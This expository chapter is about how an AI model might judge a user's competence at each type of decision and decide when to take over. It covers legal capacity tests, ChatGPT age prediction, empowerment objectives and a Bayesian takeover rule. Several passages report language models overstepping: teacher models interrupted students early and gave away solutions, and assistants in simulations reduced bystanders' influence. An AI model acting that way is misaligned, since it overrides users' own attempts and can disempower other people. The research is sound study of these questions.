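An assistant can taper protection only if it can tell how competent a person is at each type of decision. Dana at twenty-six is good at budgets but new to shares, so a single average rating would underrate her on budgets and overrate her on shares.

As a type of decision, "money" is too broad because it covers both her budget and her shares, and "the March electricity bill" is too narrow because she would count as a beginner again in April. A useful type groups decisions that need the same knowledge and go wrong in the same ways. Budgeting on freelance income, for example, requires planning for months without pay, so skill at it and skill at budgeting on a salary are only partial evidence of each other.

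Competence can vary even within one subject. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) gave 40 students tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and had them rate their own expertise each time they asked a chatbot a question. The ratings differed between subtopics and changed during a session. Some students raised their ratings as a subject became familiar, or lowered them when they met a concept they didn't know. If an assistant had estimated a student's expertise only at the start, its estimate would soon have been out of date.

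### Four sources of evidence

An assistant can judge how competent a person is from their age, their credentials, what they say and how they perform. People can fake all four, and they sometimes have reasons to look less competent than they are.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it fails | Faking more competence | Faking less competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | What people of that age can do on average | People of the same age differ widely | A child enters a false birth date | An adult poses as a teenager to avoid adverts |
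| Credentials | That someone once met a standard | The standard may be out of date or cover a different decision, and many skilled people have no certificate | A user invents a licence | A financial adviser hides a qualification to get a simpler explanation |
| What the person says | How competent they think they are, or want to seem | Beginners don't know what they are missing, and experts simplify | A beginner copies technical terms | Someone acts helpless so that the assistant does the work |
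| Performance | How well particular decisions went | Luck, outside help and easy conditions all affect results | Another AI does the task | Someone makes mistakes on purpose |

An AI can use a person's age to judge their competence before they have done anything, and this works well when skill follows age closely. Meerkat helpers use a similar cue when they choose prey for a pup by the sound of its begging calls, which change with age. But an AI can't infer from the fact that Dana is nineteen whether she has ever paid rent.

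Credentials are most useful for the decisions they were designed for. A nurse's registration is good evidence that the nurse understands drug doses, but not that they understand shares. An AI assistant's developer can check a licence with the body that issued it, which makes false claims harder, but this doesn't help someone who learned the same skill at home and has no licence.

People's claims about themselves become less reliable once something depends on them. Suppose 20% of the people who ask an assistant about buying one company's shares are experienced investors, and all of them mention it. If a quarter of the others also claim experience, half of the claims are true. Now suppose the assistant stops warning people who claim experience, and half of the others now claim it. Only a third of the claims are then true. Typing the claim takes no effort, so nothing keeps it reliable. People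 can act helpless just as easily, which resembles the regression that Trivers described in young animals.

People also misjudge themselves when they have no reason to lie. In *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025), people rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts on a type of product, such as laptops or bicycles. They then took a short factual test and tried to identify a hidden product by talking to a recommendation chatbot. Their self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. Self-described novices found the product 44.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for self-described experts.

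When Kostric and colleagues grouped people by test score instead, the top fifth succeeded 40.4% of the time and the bottom fifth 35.9%. They concluded that tests are a better guide than self-ratings. But each group had only about a hundred people, so chance could easily produce a gap that small. The study gives a good reason to distrust self-ratings, but only weak evidence that a factual test predicts how well someone will do.

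A person's performance is the most direct evidence of competence, but an assistant needs to see a lot of it. In an earlier example, Dana made sound decisions about money 60% of the time at nineteen and 80% at twenty-six. Suppose the assistant judges her competent if she gets at least 8 of 10 decisions right. At nineteen she would pass about one time in six, and at twenty-six she would fail about one time in three.

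A longer record would reduce both errors, and Dana pays bills often enough to provide one. But she may invest $20,000 only once, and if the shares then rise by 30%, she may just have been lucky. Performance is therefore better evidence of competence at small, frequent decisions than at the rare ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

Helping can also keep an assistant from getting this evidence. If it has always paid Dana's bills, it can't tell whether she is unable to do it herself or just busy. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework because she has too many other commitments, even though she wants to learn. The paper's system infers motives like these from records of what people do on their computers. It doesn't measure skill, but the example shows why handing over a task is poor evidence that someone can't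 do it.

### How the law tests capacity

When a decision is rare, a carer can examine how the person is making it instead of how earlier decisions turned out. English law takes this approach in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies mainly to people aged sixteen and over in England and Wales. The Act presumes that a person can make their own decisions. Anyone who disagrees has to show that the person probably can't make a particular decision when it needs to be made.

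Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must also be the cause. Other people must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they can't infer incapacity merely from age or appearance.

Dana at twenty-six would pass this test easily. She may be a poor investor, but inexperience is not an impairment, and she can understand that the company might fail and she would lose most of her savings. Competence comes in degrees, but legal capacity is a minimum that a person either meets or doesn't, so the assistant can explain shares to her as it would to any beginner and still treat the decision as hers.

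The Act also states that an unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. Without this rule, the assistant could treat Dana's wish to buy the shares as proof that she was incompetent, and stop her from buying them. Any disagreement with a carer could be treated as incompetence in the same way. But the official code of practice allows further investigation when someone repeatedly takes serious risks or makes a choice that is obviously out of character. If Dana had always been cautious and suddenly wanted to move all her savings within ten minutes, the assistant could reasonably check whether someone was pressuring her.

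An English case from 1993, before the Act, shows how much this approach can protect a patient's right to decide. A man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had delusions of a great career in medicine, and his surgeon had thought he would probably die without the operation. The judge nevertheless found that he could understand and weigh the information about his foot, and upheld his refusal. The judge would probably have reached the opposite result if he had assessed the man's mental health in general.

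Children under sixteen have to show that they are competent. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords considered whether doctors could give contraceptive advice to a girl under sixteen without her parents' consent. It ruled that a child can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Whether a child meets this standard, known as Gillick competence, depends on the treatment, so a thirteen-year-old might be able to consent to a plaster cast but not to heart surgery.

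A child with Gillick competence has less control over her medical treatment than an adult has. In 1992, the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a sixteen-year-old's refusal of treatment for anorexia even if she was competent to decide. A competent minor's consent to treatment is therefore more secure than her refusal. An assistant that copied this rule would let a teenager accept its help on her own authority but would not always let her decline its protection.

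The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, comes closest to describing protection that decreases gradually as a person becomes more capable. Under Article 5, parents should give direction and guidance that fit the child's "evolving capacities". Article 12 requires adults to give a child's views weight according to the child's age and maturity. Neither article includes a way to measure capacity or maturity. In practice, parents, doctors and judges, who can talk to the child, make those assessments.

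### Age prediction

A company with millions of users can't have a judge or doctor talk to each of them, so it needs a cheaper test. OpenAI chose age. In January 2026, it announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under eighteen. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model bases its estimate on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how their use changes over time. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings.

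OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the general topics people discuss can affect the prediction. The system can treat an account as a minor's even if the user gave an adult's date of birth, and a new prediction can move an adult's account into the teen version after years of ordinary use.

ChatGPT's teen version reduces content such as graphic violence, romantic role play and extreme dieting. It also changes how users get help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a feature that can recognise when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework and send them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. Age is a particularly rough guide to competence here, because a sixteen-year-old who is far ahead in algebra may get guiding questions while a forty-year-old who is failing an evening class can just get the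 answer.

The system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. It also classifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were given teen restrictions, but complaints can't show how common this mistake is.

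Even a small error rate for adults can affect many people, because most users are adults. If 10% of 1,000 users are minors and a classifier is right 90% of the time for both groups, it would misclassify 90 of the 900 adults as minors.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

Half of the people treated as minors are adults. More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of users who are minors, $d$ the share of minors that the classifier detects and $f$ the share of adults that it wrongly treats as minors. The share of adults among those treated as minors is then

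$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}$$

If the classifier detects 88% of minors, as the Wall Street Journal's figure implies, and 10% of users are minors, then about one in six users treated as minors would be adults when $f$ is 2%, and more than half would be when $f$ is 12%.

Choosing the safer settings in doubtful cases protects more minors but also restricts more adults. Suppose a more cautious version of the classifier in the table detected 98 of the 100 minors but wrongly flagged 180 of the 900 adults. It would protect 8 more minors and restrict 90 more adults. This might be a good trade if the restrictions are mild and adults can easily get them removed on appeal.

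An adult who has been placed in the teen version can appeal by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a person has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on their account. Verification isn't available on every account, but adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teen version.

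A selfie probably gives Persona another estimate of age rather than proof, so a young-looking nineteen-year-old like Dana might need to send her ID. Some people won't want to send either. If half of the 90 misclassified adults in the table appealed successfully, the other 45 would still make up a third of the 135 people treated as minors.

Classifying someone correctly doesn't ensure that the protection works. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns on children's use of media. A tester posing as a thirteen-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, talked about self-harm without triggering an alert to the parent. Other testers triggered no alert even after an hour. Some other safeguards worked. Anyone evaluating such a system needs to measure mistakes about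 age separately from failures of protection.

### Vetted access for professionals

AI companies also give some professionals capabilities that they withhold from the public. Keegan reports that in June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Anthropic had warned a month earlier that Mythos could quickly find thousands of security flaws in widely used software. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.2.

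This kind of access is meant to protect other people, so skill can't be the main test. A talented criminal could pass an exam in computer security. An applicant's employer is better evidence because it makes the applicant easier to identify and gives them something to lose. But an honest, skilled researcher who works alone may have no institution to vouch for them.

It is also hard to measure how often vetting fails. A company sees some of the misuse by people it accepted, but it never finds out what the people it refused would have done with the model, so it can hardly tell how many of them were honest. Age prediction is easier to check because a company can compare its predictions with documents.

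### Parents' estimates of their children

Parents have years of evidence about their children and still misjudge them. In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard asked 100 American parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do alone. Some tasks were familiar, such as buttoning a shirt. Two, putting on hockey gear and solving block puzzles, were new to the children. In earlier tests, children of the same age who were given only spoken guidance had completed 99% of the steps in the hockey task and all the puzzles.

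On average, the parents' estimates were about 20 percentage points too low. They were further off for practical tasks than for academic ones, and for new tasks than for familiar ones. The parents also expected the two new tasks to take about twice as long as they did.

In a second study, 30 parents made predictions about their own child and then watched the child do the hockey task and the puzzles. They again underestimated how much their child would eventually complete, but they had some sense of how difficult the child would find the tasks, since parents who gave lower estimates had children who took longer. An assistant could make the same mistake with Dana, correctly judging that she finds investing harder than budgeting but underestimating how well she can do either.

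These studies don't show that parents underestimate children in general. Nearly every child finished the tasks, so estimates could hardly be too high. Shachnai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which parents of young children often overestimated simpler skills, such as counting.

After watching, 40% of the parents said, without being asked directly, that their child was more competent than they had realised, and 37% planned to allow more independence. This is the most useful result for a designer, because parents who thought less of their child's ability also took over more of the task. The researchers suggest that parents seldom see which practical tasks their children can do because they are often in a hurry and dress the child themselves. An assistant that does Dana's budget every month has the same problem, and it could learn a lot by letting her try one month alone.

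### Language models' estimates of users

A language model usually has much less evidence than a parent. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested seven models on more than seven years of one organisation's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The models picked out skills each person had mentioned and judged whether the person knew them. Then 27 people rated their own knowledge of those skills from 0 to 100.

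The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from these self-ratings by 21 points on average, the Claude models by 27 or 28, and the GPT models by about 33. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points. The real ratings may not have been spread evenly, but five of the seven models did worse than 25, which suggests that their estimates were of little practical use.

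Newer models may do better, but part of the problem was the messages themselves. Estimates were poor for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that, more messages didn't reliably help. A lot of workplace chat is greetings and scheduling, and people know many things they never mention there. The models also gave the same low score when someone lacked a skill and when there was too little evidence to judge it. An assistant that scored Dana this way could mistake her silence about budgets for ignorance.

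Park and colleagues got much better results by judging one question at a time. Their system places a person on a five-level scale from novice to expert, using the wording of a question and the rhythm of the typing. Across 1,270 questions, its average error was 0.398 levels, compared with 1.162 levels for the best earlier method they tested.

That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. In just over half the cases, people rated themselves as novices on the question they were asking. Always answering "novice" would therefore have given an average error of about 0.95, lower than the earlier method's. The new system's average error was still less than half of that.

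Wording predicted competence more accurately than typing did. The average error was 0.488 with wording alone and 0.790 with typing alone. Either can be misleading by itself. A computer science expert who asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two scheduling methods looked like a novice from the wording, while a chemistry beginner who typed fluently looked proficient from the keystrokes. Tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also slow someone's typing, so a system that relied on typing could treat a disabled expert as a beginner.

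The system also had ten earlier questions from the same person, each with the person's rating of their own expertise. It did worse when the examples came from other people, so it would probably be least accurate for a new user, such as Dana in her first week with the assistant.

In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, people preferred answers that matched their expertise. On average, they rated answers based on the system's estimate of their expertise 3.98 out of 5, answers based on their own rating 4.01, and answers that ignored expertise 3.59. This is a good reason to adjust how an assistant explains things, but it doesn't show that people learned more or made better decisions. Someone might be most satisfied with an answer that leaves out a warning they need.

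Both sets of tests use people's self-ratings as the correct answer, even though Kostric and colleagues found that self-ratings correlate only weakly with tested knowledge. If Dana overestimated her knowledge of shares, a model that predicted her self-rating perfectly would overestimate it too. Better tests would compare the model's estimate with what people can do without help.

An assistant can also ask questions before it estimates a person's competence. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a system that does this and then fits its answer to the person's level. Its simulated users each have a set skill level, lists of concepts they do and don't know, and ways of refusing to answer. Real people can't supply such lists, so the choice of question matters. Asking Dana whether she is an experienced investor invites her to guess or exaggerate. A better question is how she would pay her rent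 if she lost her job in the same month that the shares halved. Her answer will show whether she can use the information, which is close to what the Mental Capacity Act tests.

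## Deciding when to step in

An assistant that knows roughly how well Dana budgets still has to decide whether to let her struggle with this month's budget or finish it for her, and that depends on what the help is for. If the aim is a correct budget tonight, the assistant should step in whenever it would do better than she would, which will soon be every time if it improves with each version. But it should accept a few bad budgets if the aim is for Dana to manage without it.

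### Care as preparation for independence

Kleiman-Weiner's two-period model measures care by how well the person later does alone, so its aim is independence. Gopnik and colleagues explain that a carer can undermine a person's autonomy by maximising the person's immediate benefit.

Dana's bills show how this happens. When the assistant pays them, nothing goes wrong. At nineteen, she forgets half the bills she has to pay herself, and each one she forgets costs her $30. Suppose she gets one bill a month, and after three months of practice she would forget only one in ten.

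If the assistant pays all the bills in those three months, it saves Dana $45 on average, but she then loses $15 a month once it has gone. If it lets her practise, she later loses only $3 a month, and the $12 monthly saving makes up the $45 after four months without the assistant. Those months can be spread out and needn't come at the end. A lapsed subscription or a bill that arrives on paper would count too, as long as she still remembers how to pay one. So practice can still be worthwhile even if Dana keeps an assistant for most of her life. The harm in always paying for her is easy to miss because each payment is the best thing for her at the time.

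Taken literally, the model has the opposite fault and gives the present no weight. A carer that counted only Dana's later success would let her miss the rent if she learned enough from a month of arguing with her landlord. Kleiman-Weiner's practical advice is milder, and says the carer should shape the person's surroundings, reduce the risks and let them explore safely. For Dana, that could mean a practice account with $50 in it.

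People seem to reason in a similar way about when a lesson is worth the trouble. Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, model a learner who plans with incomplete information and a carer who plans around what the learner believes. The model predicts that a carer will accept a slower or worse result now if the learner gains knowledge that will be useful later. A parent might, for example, let a child lose a game so that the child learns to persevere. Participants in their experiment likewise favoured improving the learner's knowledge over getting the task done efficiently, but only when the knowledge had future value. By that standard, an assistant that made Dana learn to fill in a form she will never see again would be wasting her time.

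Deciding when a learner is ready to act without a caregiver is a separate problem. *Value Internalization* (2024) models a learner that builds an internal copy of a caregiver's approval and disapproval, which sustains the learned behaviour after the caregiver leaves. More feedback makes the copy more accurate, but it takes the caregiver's effort and may delay the learner's productive life. *Value Internalization* suggests treating readiness as a question of marginal utility, so care should stop roughly when the benefit of another round of feedback no longer outweighs the added effort and any delay. The learner is poorly equipped to judge this because it knows little about the future it is preparing for.

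In the care of elderly people, Kleiman-Weiner shifts the aim from building capacity to preserving it. Suppose Dana's grandfather pays nine in ten of his bills correctly. In two years he will be able to pay eight in ten correctly if he keeps paying them himself, but only five in ten if the assistant takes over. The assistant should compare how he does with practice to how he would do without it. If it looked for improvement instead, it would see him getting worse, conclude that practice wasn't working, and take over. The model fails for someone with late-stage dementia, who will never act alone again but whose comfort still matters.

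### Helping less where there is most to learn

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, give weight to both periods. They study shared control, in which a person and a computer steer the same vehicle. Their system compares several short sequences of moves and scores each on how well the task would go and how much the person could learn from the situations it leads to.

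To estimate how much someone could learn in a given situation, the system compares how well they would do from there with help and without it. The gap is small if the situation is easy, because the person manages alone. It is also small if the situation is so hard that the person does badly even with the available help. In between, help makes a real difference, and Srivastava and colleagues treat that as a sign that the person is close to being able to do it. If $\alpha$ is the usual strength of the computer's steering and $\phi$ is the estimate of learnability, from 0 to 1, the system steers with strength

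$$\alpha' = \alpha(1 - \phi)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the computer's share falls to 0.08 where $\phi$ is 0.9, but stays at 0.72 where $\phi$ is 0.1.

Sixty people used the system to learn racing or parallel parking in a driving simulator. Their unassisted driving improved up to seven times as much as it did under ordinary shared control, which blends the two drivers' steering without regard to learning. They also had half as many collisions as people who practised with no help. "Up to seven times" is the best case, and a ratio can be that large partly because the comparison group hardly improved. Even so, the system both kept people safe and taught them, a combination few other studies have tested on real people.

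The result complicates the idea of tapering, because under this rule help doesn't fall steadily as overall competence rises. At nineteen, Dana can nearly manage a monthly budget but has no idea how to file a tax return, so the assistant would hold back on the budget and keep doing the tax return. The rule is also harder to apply outside a driving simulator, which produces a score every second, with and without help. An assistant would rarely have such a good measure of how well someone manages a budget, and it would have almost none for a decision like the one about the shares.

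### Assistants that increase people's options

When nobody can write down a score, a designer can try to increase a person's empowerment, which is the researchers' term for the range of things the person can bring about, whatever they turn out to want. This fits the aim of autonomy in Gopnik's account of care, and it addresses a concern about how companies now train assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that optimising AI systems for users' short-term satisfaction may inadvertently undermine their long-term empowerment, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) adds that good collaborators know when not to help.

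The mathematical definition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $A$ is what the person does and $S$ is the later state of the world, empowerment is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Say that Dana is equally likely to put her $20,000 to any of four uses, each with a different result. Anyone trying to predict the result faces 2 bits of uncertainty, and none once they know what she chose, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant quietly redirected every choice into the same savings account, her empowerment would be zero, although she might end up richer.

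Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turned this into a way of training coding assistants. They reason that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence over what happens next, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To build the training examples, they took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the next stretch of text was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose likelihood stayed above a threshold. This method doesn't require user ratings or guesses about what the programmer wants.

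Eighteen people tried the trained assistant and an untrained version of the same model, which could suggest at most 20 tokens (short chunks of text) at a time. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%, and deleted less of what they accepted. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions could easily be due to chance. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the share of problems solved was more than twice as high with one of the trained assistants as with the strongest alternative.

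The study with people shows that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right time. But some of them may have preferred it only because it was quieter, and nobody tested whether they became better programmers. The method increases what people can do *with* the assistant. If always having the assistant write routine code made them forget how to write it themselves, the training objective wouldn't measure that loss, so it is closer to the present benefit in Kleiman-Weiner's model than its name suggests.

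Good and bad options also count equally towards empowerment. A new way for Dana to send her savings to a fraudster adds as much to the total as a new way to save for a pension.

A more awkward objection is that helping one person can reduce other people's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They simulated small grids in which an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander also tried to get somewhere. The bystander had less influence than with an assistant that moved at random in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's powers and objective.

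The top of that range comes from an assistant that tried to guess the user's goal, rather than maximise the user's empowerment, and could freeze the bystander for a few moments. With the same power to freeze, an assistant that maximised empowerment harmed the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Across all the conditions, maximising empowerment harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, compared with 49% to 96% for guessing goals. Empowerment was the safer objective in this simulation, although it still often harmed the bystander.

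Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. That gave the bystander more control in about half of the layouts where there had been a problem, but the user reached fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to whole populations by combining power fairly across people and over time, but somebody still has to decide what counts as fair. Dana might reasonably question whether her assistant was working for her if it gave her flatmate's options as much weight as her own.

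### A rule for taking over

A carer who has an objective must still decide how many times to watch someone fail before stepping in. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) work this out for a parent watching a child attempt a task. At each moment the parent can wait or take over and finish the task for the child.

Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, which the parent can't see. If the child succeeds, the parent gets a reward $r_{\text{success}}$. If the parent takes over, the task still gets done, but the reward is smaller, $r_{\text{takeover}}$, because the child misses the learning and the sense of achievement. Waiting for another attempt subtracts $r_c$ from the parent's total reward, for the time or frustration involved.

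The parent's belief about $p$ takes the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, work roughly like counts of successes and failures, and the expected chance of success is

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. A parent who starts with Beta(2,2) expects the child to succeed half the time. After one failure, the parent's belief becomes Beta(2,3), and they expect success 40% of the time. A success ends the task, so $\alpha$ stays the same while the child is still trying.

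The value of being in a given position is the better of waiting and taking over:

$$V(\beta) = \max\{-r_c + m\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-m)\,V(\beta+1),\; r_{\text{takeover}}\}$$

Since $V(\beta)$ depends on $V(\beta+1)$, Shachnai and colleagues calculate backwards from some very large number of failures, after which they assume the parent would take over.

There is also a shortcut. Every failure lowers $m$, so if one more attempt isn't worth the wait now, no later attempt will be either. At that point $V(\beta+1)$ is just $r_{\text{takeover}}$. Substituting this into the equation and rearranging gives a rule, which is to wait as long as

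$$m\,(r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{takeover}}) \ge r_c$$

If $r_{\text{success}}$ is 1, $r_{\text{takeover}}$ is 0.6 and $r_c$ is 0.1, the parent waits as long as the expected chance of success is at least a quarter.

| Failures so far | Belief | Expected chance of success | Value of waiting | Value of taking over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.743 | 0.6 | Wait |
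| 1 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 0.686 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 2 | Beta(2,4) | 0.33 | 0.643 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 3 | Beta(2,5) | 0.29 | 0.614 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 4 | Beta(2,6) | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.6 | Wait (a tie) |
| 5 | Beta(2,7) | 0.22 | 0.589 | 0.6 | Take over |

This parent takes over after five failures. If the child's true chance of success is 0.3, the child will fail five times in a row with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A parent who knew the true chance would never take over, because $0.3 \times 0.4$ is 0.12, which is more than the loss from waiting. Those takeovers are mistakes, though reasonable given what the parent has seen.

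A parent who starts with Beta(1,4) expects the child to succeed only 20% of the time. The expected gain from waiting is 0.08, so this parent takes over at once. The same child, with the same skill, never gets to try, so the parent sees nothing that could correct the belief and will take over again next time.

The model treats each task separately, so it leaves out what the parent could learn from an attempt and use on later occasions. By the pessimistic parent's estimates, allowing one attempt and then taking over is worth 0.58, only 0.02 less than taking over immediately. The parent gives the child a 20% chance of succeeding, and a success would change the parent's belief to Beta(2,4). With that belief, waiting is worth 0.043 more than taking over, as the table shows. If there will be three more occasions like this one, the expected gain from allowing the attempt is larger than the 0.02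 loss. An assistant should sometimes let people try things that it expects them to fail at, provided that failure would do little harm.

The exact number of failures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the model's prose description penalizes the parent only for failed attempts, while its equation penalizes every attempt. Under the prose description, the parent with Beta(2,2) would step in only after seven failures, and even the pessimist would allow one attempt.

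If $r_{\text{success}}$ and $r_{\text{takeover}}$ are equal, the left side of the rule is zero, and a carer takes over whenever waiting has any downside, even from someone who is certain to succeed. Competence protects a person from takeovers only if the carer values the person doing the task themselves. If a developer rewards an assistant purely for finished tasks, the two rewards are equal, and better estimates of Dana's skill won't make the assistant wait. The rule can account for future benefits only through the gap between the two rewards. In the bills example, most of that gap would be the $12 a month that Dana saves later.

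### Sixty parents and a set of hockey clothes

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents at a children's museum in the United States. The parents' children, aged four and five, had to put on hockey clothes, which none of them had worn before. This took 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shinguard. The researchers measured the difficulty of each step by the average time it had taken 20 other children to do it alone.

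Before the children began, each parent read a "fun fact". Half read that putting on clothes helps children develop skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence. The others read that dressing up would help their child engage with the museum. The researchers then counted the steps each parent did for the child. Afterwards, the parents rated from 1 to 5 how capable their child was at putting on clothes.

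All three factors in the model predicted whether parents took over a step. A positive coefficient means they were more likely to do so.

| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parent rates the child as more skilled | −1.06 | −1.46 to −0.68 |
| Step takes children longer | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| Note presents dressing as a chance to learn | −0.47 | −0.87 to −0.10 |

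Parents who thought their child unskilled took over much more on the harder steps than on the easier ones (a coefficient of 0.89), while difficulty made no clear difference for parents who thought their child highly skilled (0.12). The note about learning reduced takeovers among parents with a low opinion of their child's skill (−0.83) but had almost no effect among those with a high opinion (−0.08), who presumably had less reason to take over anyway. The evidence that the note's effect differed between the two groups is weaker, with a p-value of 0.064.

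*Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2025) had already reported that the note, which described dressing as a chance to learn, cut takeovers by about half. That is a large effect for a few sentences on a card, and in the model's terms it works by raising $r_{\text{success}}$. The researchers also found that parents value academic skills more than practical ones and take over practical tasks more often, so many of them may not have thought of getting dressed as a chance to learn.

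The fitted model reproduces these patterns, but its numbers are strange. It sets $r_{\text{takeover}}$ at 0 and the ordinary reward for success at 1. The best fit has a waiting penalty of 0.001 per second and an extra reward for learning of 20, so the note makes a child's success 21 times as valuable. In the model, parents' expectations of success also fall very steeply as their ratings drop. For a step that takes 20 seconds on average, a parent who rates the child 5 out of 5 expects a 5% chance of success each second. That chance is squared to 0.25% for a rating of 4 and cubed to 0.0125% for a rating of 3.

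With these numbers, a parent who gives a 5 waits at first whatever the note says. For a parent who gives a 3, the expected gain is 0.000125 without the learning note, too little to justify waiting, and about 0.0026 with it, which is enough. So in the model, the note matters most to doubtful parents. The researchers chose the two free values to match the same data they then compared with the model, so the fit shows that parents *could* be reasoning this way but doesn't test predictions made in advance.

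The ratings are a bigger problem, because parents gave them after the task. Having just fastened six straps might have led a parent to rate the child as less capable. In their separate study of parents' estimates, Shachnai and colleagues found the same link in 49 families doing puzzles, but it was weaker (a correlation of −0.28, compared with −0.52 for the hockey clothes), and parents again gave their ratings afterwards. Among the hockey families, parents who rated their child as less capable also gave less praise, but no more or less instruction. Only the note was assigned at random, so only its effect is clearly causal.

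The sample was also small and well-off, with a median income of $175,000. Gopnik and colleagues report that parents with lower incomes take over more across several sets of data, and they are investigating whether the costs that parents perceive explain this. If a parent has a bus to catch and loses pay for being late, $r_c$ really is higher, and taking over sooner may be the right decision. Likewise, an assistant that lets Dana struggle with a form on a quiet Sunday should be quicker to finish it ten minutes before the deadline.

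### How soon language models step in

Language models seem to intervene much earlier than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play a student working through 1,500 mathematics problems, debugging tasks and brain teasers. Four larger models played the teacher. They saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once, with a message of any length.

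The teachers interrupted 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, interrupted on 98% and 100% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. The interruptions helped in the short run, turning a wrong answer into a right one in about 25% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in about 5%. But they did not improve the student's performance on a new problem that needed the same skill.

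Teo and colleagues then showed the teachers the complete reasoning, and whether the answer was right, before asking if and where they would have stepped in. The intervention rate fell to 54%, and to under 3% where the student had been right. Much of the overhelping therefore came from not knowing how the attempt would turn out, which is the uncertainty in the takeover model. The teacher models stepped in when they were uncertain, even though the experiment didn't penalize waiting. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

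Fifty people did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers. They interrupted 74% of the time, about three-quarters of the way through, while the models interrupted 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through. The models gave away the full solution in 14% of their messages, and people did so in 5%. On problems the student was going to solve, people, unlike the models, stepped in at about the same rate whether or not they knew the outcome. Some of those messages were praise and others pointed out a bad step on the way to a right answer, so a count of interruptions would wrongly treat them as needless help.

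The student was a language model, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about how people learn. The teachers' behaviour is more informative, though companies have since released stronger models that may behave differently. The test is worth repeating on them, because the alternatives measure something easier. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for example, tests support for learning by asking a model to guide a student without giving away the answer. Because the request tells the model to hold back, a good score doesn't show that an assistant would do so unprompted.

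### Staying quiet so that people keep listening

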